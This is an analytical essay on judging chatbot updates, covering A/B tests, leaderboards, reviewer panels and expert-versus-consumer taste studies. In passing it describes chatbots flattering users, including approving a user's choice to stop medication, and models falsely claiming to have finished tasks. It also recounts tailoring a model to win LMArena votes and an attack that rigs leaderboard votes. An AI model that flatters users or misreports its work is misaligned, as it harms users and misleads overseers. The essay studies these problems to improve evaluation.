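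The calculation also assumes that someone records every case. If the developer learns of only one in ten, the recorded rates fall to 0.01% and 0.02%, and the test needs about 235,000 users per group. If nobody records the harm, no number of users is enough. An A/B test that counts thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices and visits does not record that a user has stopped taking medication because a chatbot approved. If that user is grateful, the conversation may even count in the new version's favour.

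These rates are realistic. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations and found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Such a rate still matters for a popular product. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% of users would have affected another 500,000 people.

An A/B test of ordinary size is no evidence that a version is free of rare harms. Developers have to look for these harms directly, either with test conversations designed to provoke them or with automated searches through far more replies than people could rate, as in OpenAI's deployment simulations.

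### Effects that appear later

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down records how a user felt about a reply at the time. Some of the users in Sharma and colleagues' data sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written for them and soon regretted it. A recurring complaint was "It wasn't me." Any of these users who had given the draft a thumbs-up would have counted as satisfied. The researchers could see this regret only when users returned to the same conversation to express it, so they can't tell how common it is.

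Ibrahim and colleagues looked for slower effects. Their study had 1,364 participants, randomly assigned to an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. After each session, people with the affirming chatbot reported feeling better and more understood than those with the neutral one, and they found the conversations more helpful. But over the three weeks, they were less satisfied with their real social lives, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group.

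The difference is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. They also chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, where flattery was most likely to do harm. Participants did not spend less time with other people. The example is useful because the affirming version had better session ratings but a worse later outcome, so collecting more session ratings would only have made it look better.

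Return rates have the same weakness. People who used the affirming chatbot became almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends or family. A developer that counted visits would see this as growing loyalty. Longer A/B tests would help only if developers also asked users how things had turned out.

### Averages that hide groups

A win rate gives every vote the same weight. Suppose 90% of users prefer the new version by 60% to 40%, and the other 10% prefer the old one by 70% to 30%. The overall win rate is a comfortable 57%, but it doesn't show that the update was a step backwards for some users, who could be beginners, speakers of a less common language or people in a crisis. The win rate also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. A vote from someone who finds the new tone a little more pleasant cancels out a vote from someone whom the new version has seriously misled.

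Jung and colleagues found large differences of this kind on LMArena. About 30% of its prompts were about programming or AI, which suggests that developers were heavily overrepresented among the voters. The overall ranking of models had correlations above 0.93 with the rankings for server storage and home maintenance, but only 0.60 with the ranking for data processing and analysis. None of Anthropic's eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing and analysis. MiniMax‑M1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

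The remedy is to break results down by topic and type of user before looking at the total. Jung and colleagues built a tool that lets people choose and weight the topics that matter to them and see how the ranking changes. But small groups produce wide margins of error, and an analyst who examines 50 of them at the usual 5% threshold can expect two or three false alarms even if nothing is wrong. Developers can limit these false alarms by deciding in advance which groups they most need to protect.

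### Llama 4 Maverick and public leaderboards

LMArena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, declares a tie or marks both as bad. The votes produce a public ranking on an Elo-type scale. Developers advertise their positions in the ranking, so they have a strong incentive to build models that win votes.

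In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download and advertised an LMArena score of 1417, the second highest. The score belonged to an unreleased "experimental chat version" that wrote longer, chattier replies with plenty of emojis. When people noticed the difference, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons involving that version, said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model for human preference, and tightened its rules. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd.

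Voters really did prefer the experimental version's replies. The ranking misled readers because they thought it measured a different model, and probably also because they took popularity in short chats as a sign of general ability. For release decisions, the lesson is that a model can gain many votes through changes in manner alone.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) describes a less visible way to climb the ranking. LMArena let some companies test many private variants and publish only the score they liked. The paper reports that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the analysis, but picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate a model's quality. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points too high. A developer that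 A/B tests several candidates and launches the winner overestimates it for the same reason, unless it tests the winner again on new users.

Outsiders can also cheat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang et al., 2025) showed that an attacker could identify the model behind an anonymous reply more than 95% of the time. In a simulation of the leaderboard, the attacker could then move a chosen model up or down with about a thousand dishonest votes. Huang and colleagues worked with the site's developers on defences, such as better detection of automated voting.

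None of this has made the leaderboard less important. LMArena shortened its name to Arena in January 2026, and by June its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). In October it raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Arena presents itself as the neutral third party that AI needs, but some of the companies it ranks also pay it for evaluations.

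Arena, which built its business on asking people which answer they prefer, has also added an alignment ranking to its leaderboards to measure some faults separately. According to IT之家, the ranking covers whether models take actions that nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models led the preliminary version, and Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth.

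### What preference data does better than a panel

Users bring a wider range of tasks than any panel could invent. Jung and colleagues sorted the LMArena prompts into 400 topics, including cooking, religion, accounting and network faults, and that site's visitors are a narrower group than the users of a major chatbot. Ten reviewers working full-time would see only a small part of this range. If an update makes the model worse at something the reviewers never try, the first sign may be a drop in users' ratings for that topic.

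Large samples also make small improvements measurable. Besides varying sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann randomly ran some conversations on GPT‑5.2 and others on the older GPT‑4o, without telling users which. Over about 9,000 choices, people were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again after using GPT‑5.2. A vote among ten reviewers has a margin of error of about 31 points, which is too large to reveal such a difference, however skilled the reviewers are.

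The most important advantage of preference tests is that users don't share the developer's assumptions. Experts on a subject can agree with one another and still be wrong about how everyone else will respond. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict how a sycophantic chatbot would affect decisions in their experiment. More than 82% expected it to push people further in the direction they were already leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, but it moved people back towards the middle, apparently because it also raised points they had overlooked. Only six of the 249 researchers predicted both this moderating effect and that extra sycophancy would weaken it.

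Those researchers were forecasting behaviour rather than reviewing a model, but a reviewer who predicts that users will hate a new tone is making a similar forecast. A preference test can check that forecast within days. The check is independent only if the developer has not trained the model on the same kind of rating.

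## Selecting, training and checking a panel of reviewers

Preference tests can't reveal faults that users enjoy or fail to notice, so a developer needs reviewers to find them. The value of the reviewers' objections depends on how good their judgment is, and reputation is a poor guide to a reviewer's judgment.

*An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (Hodgson, 2008) tested expert wine judges over four years, with 65 to 70 judges each year. Each panel of four tasted a flight of 30 wines that included three glasses from the same bottle. About 10% of the judges scored all three glasses within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine anything from a bronze to a gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, which is mildly encouraging for release reviews, where reviewers must decide whether to object.

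Sensory scientists screen candidates, agree on a vocabulary with reference examples, have panellists practise with feedback, collect blind judgements from each panellist separately, and then test the panel itself. A developer can use the same steps to build a panel that reviews model behaviour.

### Screening candidates

Food researchers often use triangle tests to choose a panel from a larger group. Djekic and colleagues also list a two-alternative test, in which the candidate gets two samples and says which is sweeter, for example. For some panels, the pass mark is between 60% and 80%.

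The two-alternative test suits text better. Two biscuits from one recipe are nearly identical, but a model words its reply differently each time, so one of any three replies will stand out for some reason. To test whether candidates notice flattery, staff could take 20 ordinary replies and add a sentence or two of undeserved praise to a copy of each. The candidate picks the more flattering reply in each pair. The right answer does not depend on anyone's opinion, because staff added the praise themselves. Someone who guesses gets 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

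Candidates also need to be articulate and have enough time. Ares and Varela report that companies often staff their panels with employees for whom tasting is the lowest priority. This produces a "pool of semi-trained assessors" that the company treats as a trained panel. The same could easily happen with model designers who fit reviews in before a launch.

It also matters what candidates are used to. In *Consumer Product Testing* (1965), the consultancy Arthur D. Little described its test of a new instant coffee. People who drank only instant had grown used to the insipid flavour of the brands then on sale, while people who knew brewed coffee recognised what was good about the new one. Reviewers who talk to the same chatbot all day may likewise stop noticing how much it flatters them, so a panel should include some people who regularly use other models.

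### Turning "feels off" into a score

Without shared instructions, people test models in different ways. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, 82% of respondents had tested models informally, most often on tasks from their own work or by comparing answers side by side. Some had favourite test prompts, and some repeated a prompt to see whether the answer stayed the same. If two such testers disagree about a model, they may have asked it different things, judged different qualities, or both.

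When several reviewers say that a version feels off, staff rerun the troubling conversations on the old version. Each reviewer then writes down how the replies differ before hearing anyone else's view. Suppose the lists contain "fake", "annoying", "gushing", "agrees with everything" and "tells me I'm brilliant". "Fake" is too vague to score, and "annoying" only expresses dislike. The other three describe at least two behaviours, praising the user and agreeing with the user, and a reply can do one without the other.

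The panel might define the first as unearned praise, meaning praise for the user or their idea that nothing in the conversation supports. The panel then needs reference examples, or anchors, for the scale. In the example below, the user has no customers and plans to quit their job to sell hand-knitted phone covers.

| Score | Anchor reply |
|---|---|
| 0 (none) | "Try selling ten before you resign." |
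| 2 (low) | "Knitted covers are a nice idea. Try selling ten before you resign." |
| 5 (middle) | "This is a strong plan, and you've clearly thought it through. Try selling ten before you resign." |
| 8 (high) | "This is a brilliant plan, and you have the rare vision of a born founder. Try selling ten before you resign." |

The advice is the same in every anchor, so reviewers learn to score only the praise. Real anchors would be whole transcripts, with several for each level. Once the panel has scored a few dozen replies from each version, the complaint can be restated as a testable claim, such as that the average score for unearned praise has risen from 1.5 to 4.

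*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) similarly splits the idea of a "supportive" reply into nine behaviours, chosen with a clinical psychologist. For each behaviour, a rater first marks whether it is present and, if so, rates its strength from 1 to 4 using written examples. One behaviour is endorsing the user's guesses about other people's motives, and its level 3 example is "They clearly don't respect you." Asking about presence first shows whether a rater who disagrees missed the behaviour or only rated it lower. However, several of the published scales define level 1 as the absence of the behaviour, which is a flaw because raters should use the scale only after marking the behaviour present.

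The nine behaviours fell into three groups: soothing the user, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the user's own view. Across 8,930 replies to people's posts about their troubles, endorsement was almost unrelated to soothing (correlation 0.04), so a single score for supportiveness would have hidden how much the model endorsed users' views. The model soothed more than it did by default when the researchers told it to act as either a close friend or a therapist, but it endorsed more as a friend and less as a therapist.

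Untrained raters scored the friend and the therapist as about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. Even with a simplified version of the scales, a majority of these raters spotted only 18 of the 30 endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both marked. Reviewers therefore need practice as well as a good definition.

Building a scale purely from what experts say they look for is also risky. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a language model to reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. Giving the model an expert's written criteria as well as their background made it less accurate for seven of the nine. The experts had written the criteria after scoring, so they may have been rationalising, or much of their skill may be hard to put into words. Either way, anchors should come from replies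 that reviewers have scored.

### Practising with feedback

Olive (2010), in *A Method For Training Listeners and Selecting Program For Listening Tests*, describes a method from his audio research in the 1990s. A computer adds a distortion to a piece of music, and the listener identifies it and rates its strength. Because the added distortion is known, the computer can measure each listener's accuracy and consistency.

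For model behaviour, staff would add faults of varying strength to sound replies, much as in the screening test. A trainee scores each reply, sees the intended score beside the nearest anchor, and tries again. Early exercises can contain one obvious fault. Later ones should include faint faults, several faults at once, and warm replies that give the user deserved praise, because a reviewer who marks down all warmth will report faults that aren't there.

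The exercises also show which test material is useful. Olive found that most of the variation in a listener's performance came from the choice of music, because some pieces expose a distortion that others mask. Prompts probably also differ in how well they expose a model's flaws. For example, a model has more opportunity to flatter a user who asks for feedback on a first novel than one who asks for the name of a capital city.

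There is no agreed amount of practice for panellists. According to Djekic and colleagues, recommendations for food panels range from 10 hours to more than 100, and the papers that gave details typically described up to ten sessions of about an hour and a half. Ares and Varela report that panellists improve most in the first few sessions. To maintain their skills, ISO 8586, the international standard on selecting and training assessors, recommends checking those skills twice a year and, ideally, having panellists take part every week. A panel that meets only before a major release would fall well short of this.

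### Judging blind and alone

During the evaluation, all reviewers score the same transcripts. Staff remove the version names, mix replies from the old and new versions in random order, and keep the scores private until everyone has finished. If reviewers share opinions before then, one confident person may sway the others' scores.

Blinding is harder with text than in food tasting, because a reviewer may recognise a version by its emojis or favourite phrases. Staff can check whether blinding worked by asking reviewers at the end to guess which version wrote each transcript. Chi and colleagues asked their untrained raters a similar question about the friend, therapist and default versions, and 48% of guesses were right, compared with 33% expected by chance.

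The set of transcripts needs some long conversations, because flattery that builds up over an hour won't show in single replies. Reviewers should also continue to explore the model freely, in a separate stage before the blind scoring, to find faults that no scale covers yet.

Ali Schultz, sensory manager at the New Belgium brewery, told the standards organisation ASTM that assessors learn "to be as much like a machine as possible". Ares and Varela doubt that anyone can do this very well, since expectations and context affect even practised tasters. A panel is still usefully like an instrument in that its owner can measure its errors.

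### Testing the panel

Three properties matter most in a panel of reviewers. Repeatability is how closely a reviewer's scores match when they score the same item again without being told it is a repeat. Discrimination is how well a reviewer's scores separate items that really differ. Agreement is how closely different reviewers' scores for the same item match.

For repeatability, the tester slips some transcripts in twice and calculates

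s = √(Σd² / 2m)

where d is the difference between a reviewer's two scores for a transcript and m is the number of transcripts repeated. The result is the typical error of a single score, in points on the scale.

The F statistic is a common measure of discrimination. It divides the variation in a reviewer's scores between groups of items, such as transcripts from two different models, by the variation within the groups. If a reviewer scores at random, F will average around 1.

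For agreement on a scale, testers often use the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC = V(transcripts) / [V(transcripts) + V(reviewers) + V(error)]

V(transcripts) is the variance due to real differences between transcripts, V(reviewers) is the variance due to some reviewers being harsher than others, and V(error) is the remaining variance. By a common convention, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent.

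Suppose six reviewers score ten transcripts for unearned praise from 0 to 10. Five come from a sound model and three from a model that staff have deliberately made too flattering. The last two are hidden repeats of the second transcript from each model.

| Reviewer | Sound model | Faulty model | Repeats (sound, faulty) | s | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 0, 3, 1 | 7, 8, 6 | 2, 8 | 0 | 49 |
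| B | 0, 2, 1, 3, 2 | 6, 8, 7 | 3, 7 | 0.7 | 46 |
| C | 3, 4, 2, 5, 3 | 8, 10, 8 | 4, 9 | 0.5 | 40 |
| D | 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | 6, 3, 7 | 5, 8 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| E | 3, 3, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 4, 3 | 3, 4 | 0 | 2.2 |
| F | 1, 3, 1, 2, 1 | 7, 7, 6 | 2, 7 | 0.5 | 75 |

With this many transcripts, F has to exceed about 6 before chance is an unlikely explanation. D fails on both measures, and D's repeat scores differed by four points on one transcript and five on another. E's scores are perfectly repeatable, but almost all of them are 3s, so they would never reveal a faulty model. A developer that checked only repeatability would have rated E as highly as A.

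The ICC for all six reviewers, leaving out the repeats, is 4.25 / (4.25 + 0.39 + 2.19), or 0.62. Without D and E, it rises to 0.88. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from C, who scores about 1.8 points higher than A, B and F but ranks the transcripts in much the same way. Going over the anchors again with C might fix this. If C's scores were 1.8 points lower, the ICC would be 0.97.

D and E need more practice because they failed tests with known answers. Dropping a reviewer merely for disagreeing would be a mistake, since that person may have noticed something the others missed.

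A real test should be larger, because with only two repeats, B's typical error of 0.7 is compatible with a true value from about 0.4 to 4.4. ISO 11132, the standard for checking a panel's performance, recommends three or four products, at least eight attributes and two or three sessions. Food scientists often skip such checks, and only about 12% of the papers that Djekic and colleagues reviewed had validated the panel's training.

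For yes-or-no judgements, the simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two reviewers give the same answer. This can mislead when one answer is much more common. Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026), two experts on dangerous goods checked an AI judge's work. They agreed in 66% of cases on whether its explanations were good enough, but they would have agreed in 61% by chance, so kappa was only 0.12. They agreed in 96% of cases on whether its scores were valid, and kappa was 0.79.

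### What practice changes

Practice reliably improves how people describe what they perceive, but it is less certain to sharpen perception itself. Ares and Varela cite several studies in which trained assessors told samples apart better than consumers did, and several others in which training made no difference. They suspect that much of the advantage comes from being familiar with the test and having words for the answers.

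Beer is one of the better-studied cases. *The influence of training and expertise on the multisensory perception of beer*, by Van Doorn, Watson and colleagues, reviews 12 papers. In one, 22 people spent an hour a week for 11 weeks learning to recognise flavours that the researchers had added to beer. Afterwards, they sorted a set of beers by similarity in much the same way as 18 untrained people. But they recognised the added lilac and metallic notes as faults, while the untrained group missed them and called the same beers "light" and "insipid". In a later study by the same researchers, people learned the vocabulary early, but their perception improved only after about 44 hours of practice.

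Skill gained through training often fails to carry over to unfamiliar products. In *Do trained assessors generalize their knowledge to new stimuli?*, Abdi, Valentin and Chollet (2005) trained people on beer for two years. The trained group then told familiar beers apart better than novices did, but had no advantage with new beers. They were also better at matching beers to descriptions, even when the beers were new. In *Becoming a beer expert*, beer drinkers learned from feedback to classify particular beers as top- or bottom-fermented, but couldn't classify others.

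If the same is true of text, a panel that has practised scoring unearned praise will score it accurately, but may be no better than anyone else at noticing that a new model reports work it hasn't done or discourages users from talking to their friends. The panel could still be useful once someone has noticed such a fault, because the ability to describe things precisely seems to carry over to new faults.

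A developer can test whether training helps reviewers find unfamiliar kinds of fault by leaving one kind out of the practice material, including it in the test, and comparing the panel with untrained colleagues. If the panel does no better, a clean result from it means only that the kinds of fault it trained on are absent. Using more varied practice material or including a few untrained people in the exploratory sessions might help.

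The findings on beer tasting may not apply to reviewing chatbots, since they don't reliably apply even to wine tasting. Van Doorn and colleagues describe a wine study in which perception improved early and vocabulary late, the reverse of the order in beer. Many of the beer studies were also small, and one had only ten people in each group.

### Trained and untrained judges compared

The best-known comparison outside food is Sean Olive's study of loudspeakers, *Differences in Performance and Preference of Trained versus Untrained Listeners* (2003). Over 18 months, 12 trained and 256 untrained listeners heard four pieces of music on the same four loudspeakers and rated how much they liked the sound on an 11-point scale. *Do Untrained Listeners Prefer the Same Loudspeakers as Trained Listeners?* (Olive, 2008) explains that neither the listeners nor the people running the test knew which loudspeaker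 was playing, and that a machine moved each one into the same position.

Both groups ranked the loudspeakers in essentially the same order, although the trained listeners gave lower ratings. The difference in performance was much larger. Olive calculated an F statistic for each listener, and the trained group's average was between 3 and 27 times as high as the averages of the four untrained groups. Olive (2008), in *Differences in Performances of Trained Versus Untrained Listeners*, gives the untrained groups' results as a share of the trained listeners' score:

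| Group | Share of trained listeners' F |
|---|---|
| Audio retailers | 35% |
| Professional audio reviewers | 20% |
| Audio marketing and sales staff | 10% |
| College students | 4% |

The students tended to give all four loudspeakers similar, high ratings. The professional reviewers did worse than people who sell the equipment, and far worse than people who had practised with feedback. This result surprised Olive most, and it supports the lesson from Hodgson's wine judges.

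Olive concluded that the trained listeners' preferences can safely stand in for the public's. Four loudspeakers are too few to support that conclusion, and it would be unsafe to extend it to chatbots. The listeners gave their highest ratings to the loudspeakers that reproduced sound most evenly, so technical quality and popular taste agreed, but the two conflicted in several of the experiments on sycophancy. The performance result is more relevant to AI reviewers, whose task is to detect differences.

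Arthur D. Little made a similar comparison by giving two toothpastes to its own panel, whose members it had chosen for being discriminating and communicative, and to a national panel twice as large. The article reports that both panels showed the same preference trends for the same reasons, but that the firm's own panel gave "more definitive" information. It includes no scores or statistical tests, so readers can't tell how much more definitive that information was. The firm also had an interest in the result because it was selling clients the use of its panel.

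### How far experts agree about AI output

Research from 2026 shows that experts sometimes agree closely about AI output and sometimes hardly at all. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest levels of agreement. Three psychiatrists discussed the scales and practised together for 90 minutes. They then separately rated 360 AI replies to invented messages from people with mental health problems, without knowing which model had written each one. Their agreement (ICC) on eight scales ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on attention disorders.

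The reviewers disagreed most on the scale for boundaries, which rated how clear a reply was about the limits of what an AI can do. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 out of 5, reserving high scores for replies that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. Another was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements reflect different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve them.

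This is only partly convincing. Whether a reply reminds the user that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help are both matters of fact, so raters could score them separately with little dispute. They would still disagree about whether a model should give the reminder every time, but that is a question for whoever writes the behaviour specification. The low ICCs may also be partly due to the replies. The psychiatrists' average ratings were fairly high, between 3.64 and 4.19 out of 5, and an ICC falls when the items being rated hardly differ.

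Narrower questions seem to help reviewers agree. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, practising clinicians who had calibrated their judgements reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The test's developers had narrowed its questions and arranged them so that each answer leads to the next question. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) reports substantial agreement even among raters who were not clinicians, using criteria that the researchers had written with psychologists and psychiatrists. These studies used different material from Jafari and colleagues, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

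The same reviewers can also agree on one property and not on another. Chi and colleagues' two clinically trained raters had a kappa of 0.80 for soothing and 0.69 for offering another view, but only 0.40 for endorsement, the closest of the three to sycophancy. They rated only 60 replies, so the margin of error on the endorsement figure is wide, from 0.04 to 0.64. Developers should report agreement separately for each property, because a good overall figure can hide a scale that doesn't work.

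Overall verdicts vary just as much. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts agreed 86% of the time on which of two AI-written literature reviews was more useful. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), experts comparing AI-generated research ideas agreed on overall quality 57% of the time, counting ties as half a vote for each side. Yet the ranking of models in the second study barely changed when the researchers left out a random half of the experts. Individual differences largely average out over more than 6,000 votes, but a release panel of six people is too small for that.

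Experts' own judgements also drift. Lin and colleagues asked experts to score some of the business proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, though none changed by more than one point. All the percentages they report are multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been very small. Still, a developer that wants to compare a new version of a model with one scored months earlier should have the panel score both in one session.

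High agreement doesn't prove that reviewers are right, because they may share a bias. *LitReview Arena* also used two AI models as judges, and they agreed with each other more than 70% of the time on every quality, including some on which they often disagreed with the experts. The researchers suspect that both models favoured polished writing over well-supported claims. Human reviewers who have worked together for years, on the same model and with the same specification, could similarly develop a shared taste. Planted faults are a safeguard because the right answer doesn't depend on what the panel thinks. They test whether reviewers can find a fault, but not whether the panel's warnings predict harm to users.

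## Where expert standards were a poor guide to what people wanted

Reviewers can spot every planted fault and agree closely with one another, but object to things that users like. If that happens often, giving reviewers a veto would let a few employees keep improvements from millions of people. Researchers have compared expert standards with customers' tastes in cheese, beef and wine for decades, and their results are the best argument against that veto.

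### Cheese with defects that buyers liked

In 1979 McBride and Hall published an Australian study of cheese grading, subtitled "An inevitable discrepancy". Official graders scored 12 cheeses, and each consumer compared two of them. According to Kraggerud's *Control of cheese quality* (2011), the grades had little or no correlation with the consumers' opinions. McBride and Hall concluded that grading was of dubious value and suggested that packers sort cheese by the strength of a few flavours instead. Kraggerud objects that the consumers tried only 17 different pairs (12 cheeses make 66 possible pairs).

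*Perception of cheese* (Hersleth, Ilseng and colleagues, 2005) repeated the comparison in Norway. Five experts scored 12 cheeses, and 110 consumers then judged five of them. According to FoodNavigator's *Focus on consumer tastes, urges study*, part of the experts' job was to predict which products consumers would reject. Yet one segment of consumers gave the experts' lowest-rated cheese a higher score, possibly because they liked a flavour or texture that the experts considered a defect. One reversal among five cheeses is modest evidence, but a larger test produced a similar result.

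Kraggerud, who worked for the Norwegian dairy company TINE, had five of its authorised experts score seven samples of a mild, semi-hard cheese. Then 342 people, nearly all of whom ate such cheese more than once a week, rated how much they liked each sample.

| Cheese | Experts' score (1–5) | Consumers' liking (1–9) | Faults the experts named |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.0 | 5.65 | none |
| A | 3.5 | 5.69 | bitter |
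| F | 3.3 | 5.91 | doughy, sour, bitter |
| B | 2.9 | 6.11 | many small holes, sour |
| G | 2.9 | 5.33 | doughy, sour, bitter, salty |
| C | 2.8 | 4.27 | firm, non-typical flavour |
| E | 2.5 | 5.71 | doughy, sour, bitter |

The correlation between the experts' and consumers' scores is only about 0.24, and it disappears when cheese C, which both groups disliked, is excluded. Cheese E fell below TINE's threshold for ordinary sale, so it would have been used in grated or processed cheese. Consumers liked it as much as D, the experts' favourite. The differences among the five best-liked cheeses could be due to chance, so the results don't establish that consumers preferred E, but consumers showed no sign of minding the faults for which the experts ranked it last.

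Consumers were also divided in a way the average doesn't show. The largest group with similar tastes, 96 people, broadly agreed with the experts and liked a ripe, aromatic cheese, but it was still a minority of the consumers. Two other groups, of 89 and 76 people, wanted a softer cheese than the experts approved of.

### How a list of defects becomes outdated

TINE's experts score how closely a cheese matches a written specification rather than how good it is. For this cheese, the specification calls for a semi-firm texture and 5 to 20 evenly spread holes, 3 to 8 millimetres wide, in each cross-section. Cheese B lost marks partly for its many small holes, but consumers liked it best. Kraggerud acknowledges that the specification came from experts' ideas of quality and did not necessarily reflect consumers' views.

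A defect can be put on a grading list for a good reason. Irregular holes, for example, may be a sign of unwanted bacteria in the milk. If the dairy later solves that problem, the holes are no longer a sign of contamination, but graders who have learned the list will keep marking them down. Their training makes this more likely. A TINE candidate attends 20 to 30 sessions over about a year and then takes a test based mainly on repeatability and agreement with reference assessors, so someone who shared the public's taste for softer cheese and scored accordingly would fail.

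Experts can also apply a specification to a product it doesn't fit. TINE's experts scored cheeses of different ages against a description of young cheese, without knowing how old each cheese was. The share of scores below the threshold rose from 13% at eight weeks to 24% at 40 weeks. Some people choose extra-mature cheese, and the company has a separate specification for it.

AI reviewers could make the same mistake. If they learned to penalize bulleted lists because an early model used them to pad weak answers, they might still mark down a later model that uses lists well.

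Kraggerud responds to McBride and Hall that the discrepancy is not inevitable. If a company bases its specification on consumer tests, experts who check products against it are checking for what consumers like. This is sensible, and a developer could likewise test the style rules in its behaviour specification on users. But it is not a complete answer, because TINE's experts and customers disagreed even though the company already ran regular consumer studies. No single specification could have satisfied all three groups of consumers, either.

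### Beef graded by the people who eat it

In the late 1990s, the Australian beef industry set up Meat Standards Australia (MSA), a grading scheme meant to tell shoppers how good a piece of beef would be to eat. Its designers based the grades on ratings from ordinary consumers rather than a trained panel. *Consumer assessment of eating quality* (Watson, Gee and colleagues, 2008) explains why. Trained tasters give more consistent scores, but training may also move their average away from the public's. The designers accepted less consistent scores in return for a more valid measure of what the public likes.

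The trade-off can be written as

expected squared error = bias² + variance / m

where bias is the gap between a group's long-run average and the public's, variance is the spread of individual scores, and m is the number of tasters. Suppose that consumers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and no bias, while a trained panel's have a standard deviation of 8 and a bias of 10. With ten tasters, the typical error is √(400/10), or 6.3 points, for the consumers and √(100 + 64/10), or 10.3, for the panel. With 100 tasters, the consumers' error falls to 2 points and the panel's is still 10. These numbers are invented, but they show why a very consistent panel can be the worse guide to what people like.

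Each MSA taster receives seven samples, beginning with one of presumed middling quality. They mark each sample for tenderness, juiciness, flavour and overall liking, and also choose one of four descriptions: unsatisfactory, good everyday, better than everyday, or premium. The researchers looked for the weighted average of the four marks that best predicted the description. In one set of results, the boundary between "unsatisfactory" and "good everyday" was

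0.33 × tenderness + 0.03 × juiciness + 0.10 × flavour + 0.54 × overall liking = 41.8

They then settled on one simple set of weights for all grades, giving less to overall liking and more to the other three. Ten people taste each cut. The analysts discard the two highest and two lowest scores, in case someone has marked the wrong end of a scale, and average the remaining six.

To turn that average into a grade, MSA had to judge which mistakes were worse. A pass mark of about 42 would have misclassified the fewest samples but let through a fair amount of beef that people found unsatisfactory. MSA set the mark at 48, which protected shoppers better but rejected more beef that people found acceptable. It later lowered the mark to 46.5, as it got better at predicting a cut's score from carcass data.

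MSA had first tried fixed rules for how producers should raise and process cattle. Meat & Livestock Australia, an industry body, reports that rules strict enough to exclude bad beef also excluded a lot of good beef, and looser rules let too much bad beef through. A prediction model based on consumers' scores separated good beef from bad much better.

An AI developer could use most of this method, but discarding extreme scores would be risky. When people rate steak, such scores are often mistakes in filling out the form, but with a chatbot they may come from the one user in ten whom it has seriously misled.

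### Wine and trained taste

Wine experts are supposed to help other people choose wine, so it matters whether the two groups like the same wines. *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analysed 6,175 ratings from 17 tastings in the United States. The 506 tasters tried 523 wines costing from $1.65 to $150 a bottle and rated each one bad, okay, good or great. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. About 12% of the tasters had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and counted as experts.

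If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the researchers' model predicts that non-experts will rate the more expensive one about four points lower on a 100-point scale and experts about seven points higher. The experts' preference for expensive wine is only marginally significant, but the difference between the two groups is clear. The effects are small, with price and training together explaining about half a percent of the variation in ratings. The tasters were volunteers, and many of them probably worked in the food and wine trades.

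Goldstein and colleagues also describe a triangle test by another researcher, Weil, in which drinkers compared a vintage that a famous critic had praised with one that he had rated between average and appalling. Only 41% picked out the odd glass of three, compared with 33% expected by chance, and those who did were about as likely to prefer the lower-rated vintage as the praised one. Experts who correctly see a difference between two products may still misjudge which one other people would prefer.

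*Judging wine quality* (Hopfer and Heymann, 2014) compared experts, consumers and trained panellists using 27 Cabernet Sauvignons from a Californian competition. The wines included a top scorer, a middling wine and the lowest scorer from each of nine regions. According to Wines & Vines' *How Useful Is a Wine Expert's Opinion?*, 15 trained panellists described the wines, while 28 experts and 174 consumers rated their liking for each wine and its quality. Every wine got a high quality rating from some consumers and a low one from others. For some consumers, neither liking nor perceived quality was related to the competition scores.

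Wine judges' inconsistency may explain part of this mismatch, but not all of it, because the 28 experts came fairly close to the competition's scores. The experts and judges shared a standard that many drinkers did not. Heymann answered "Absolutely" when asked whether people looking for a wine they would personally like should avoid experts.

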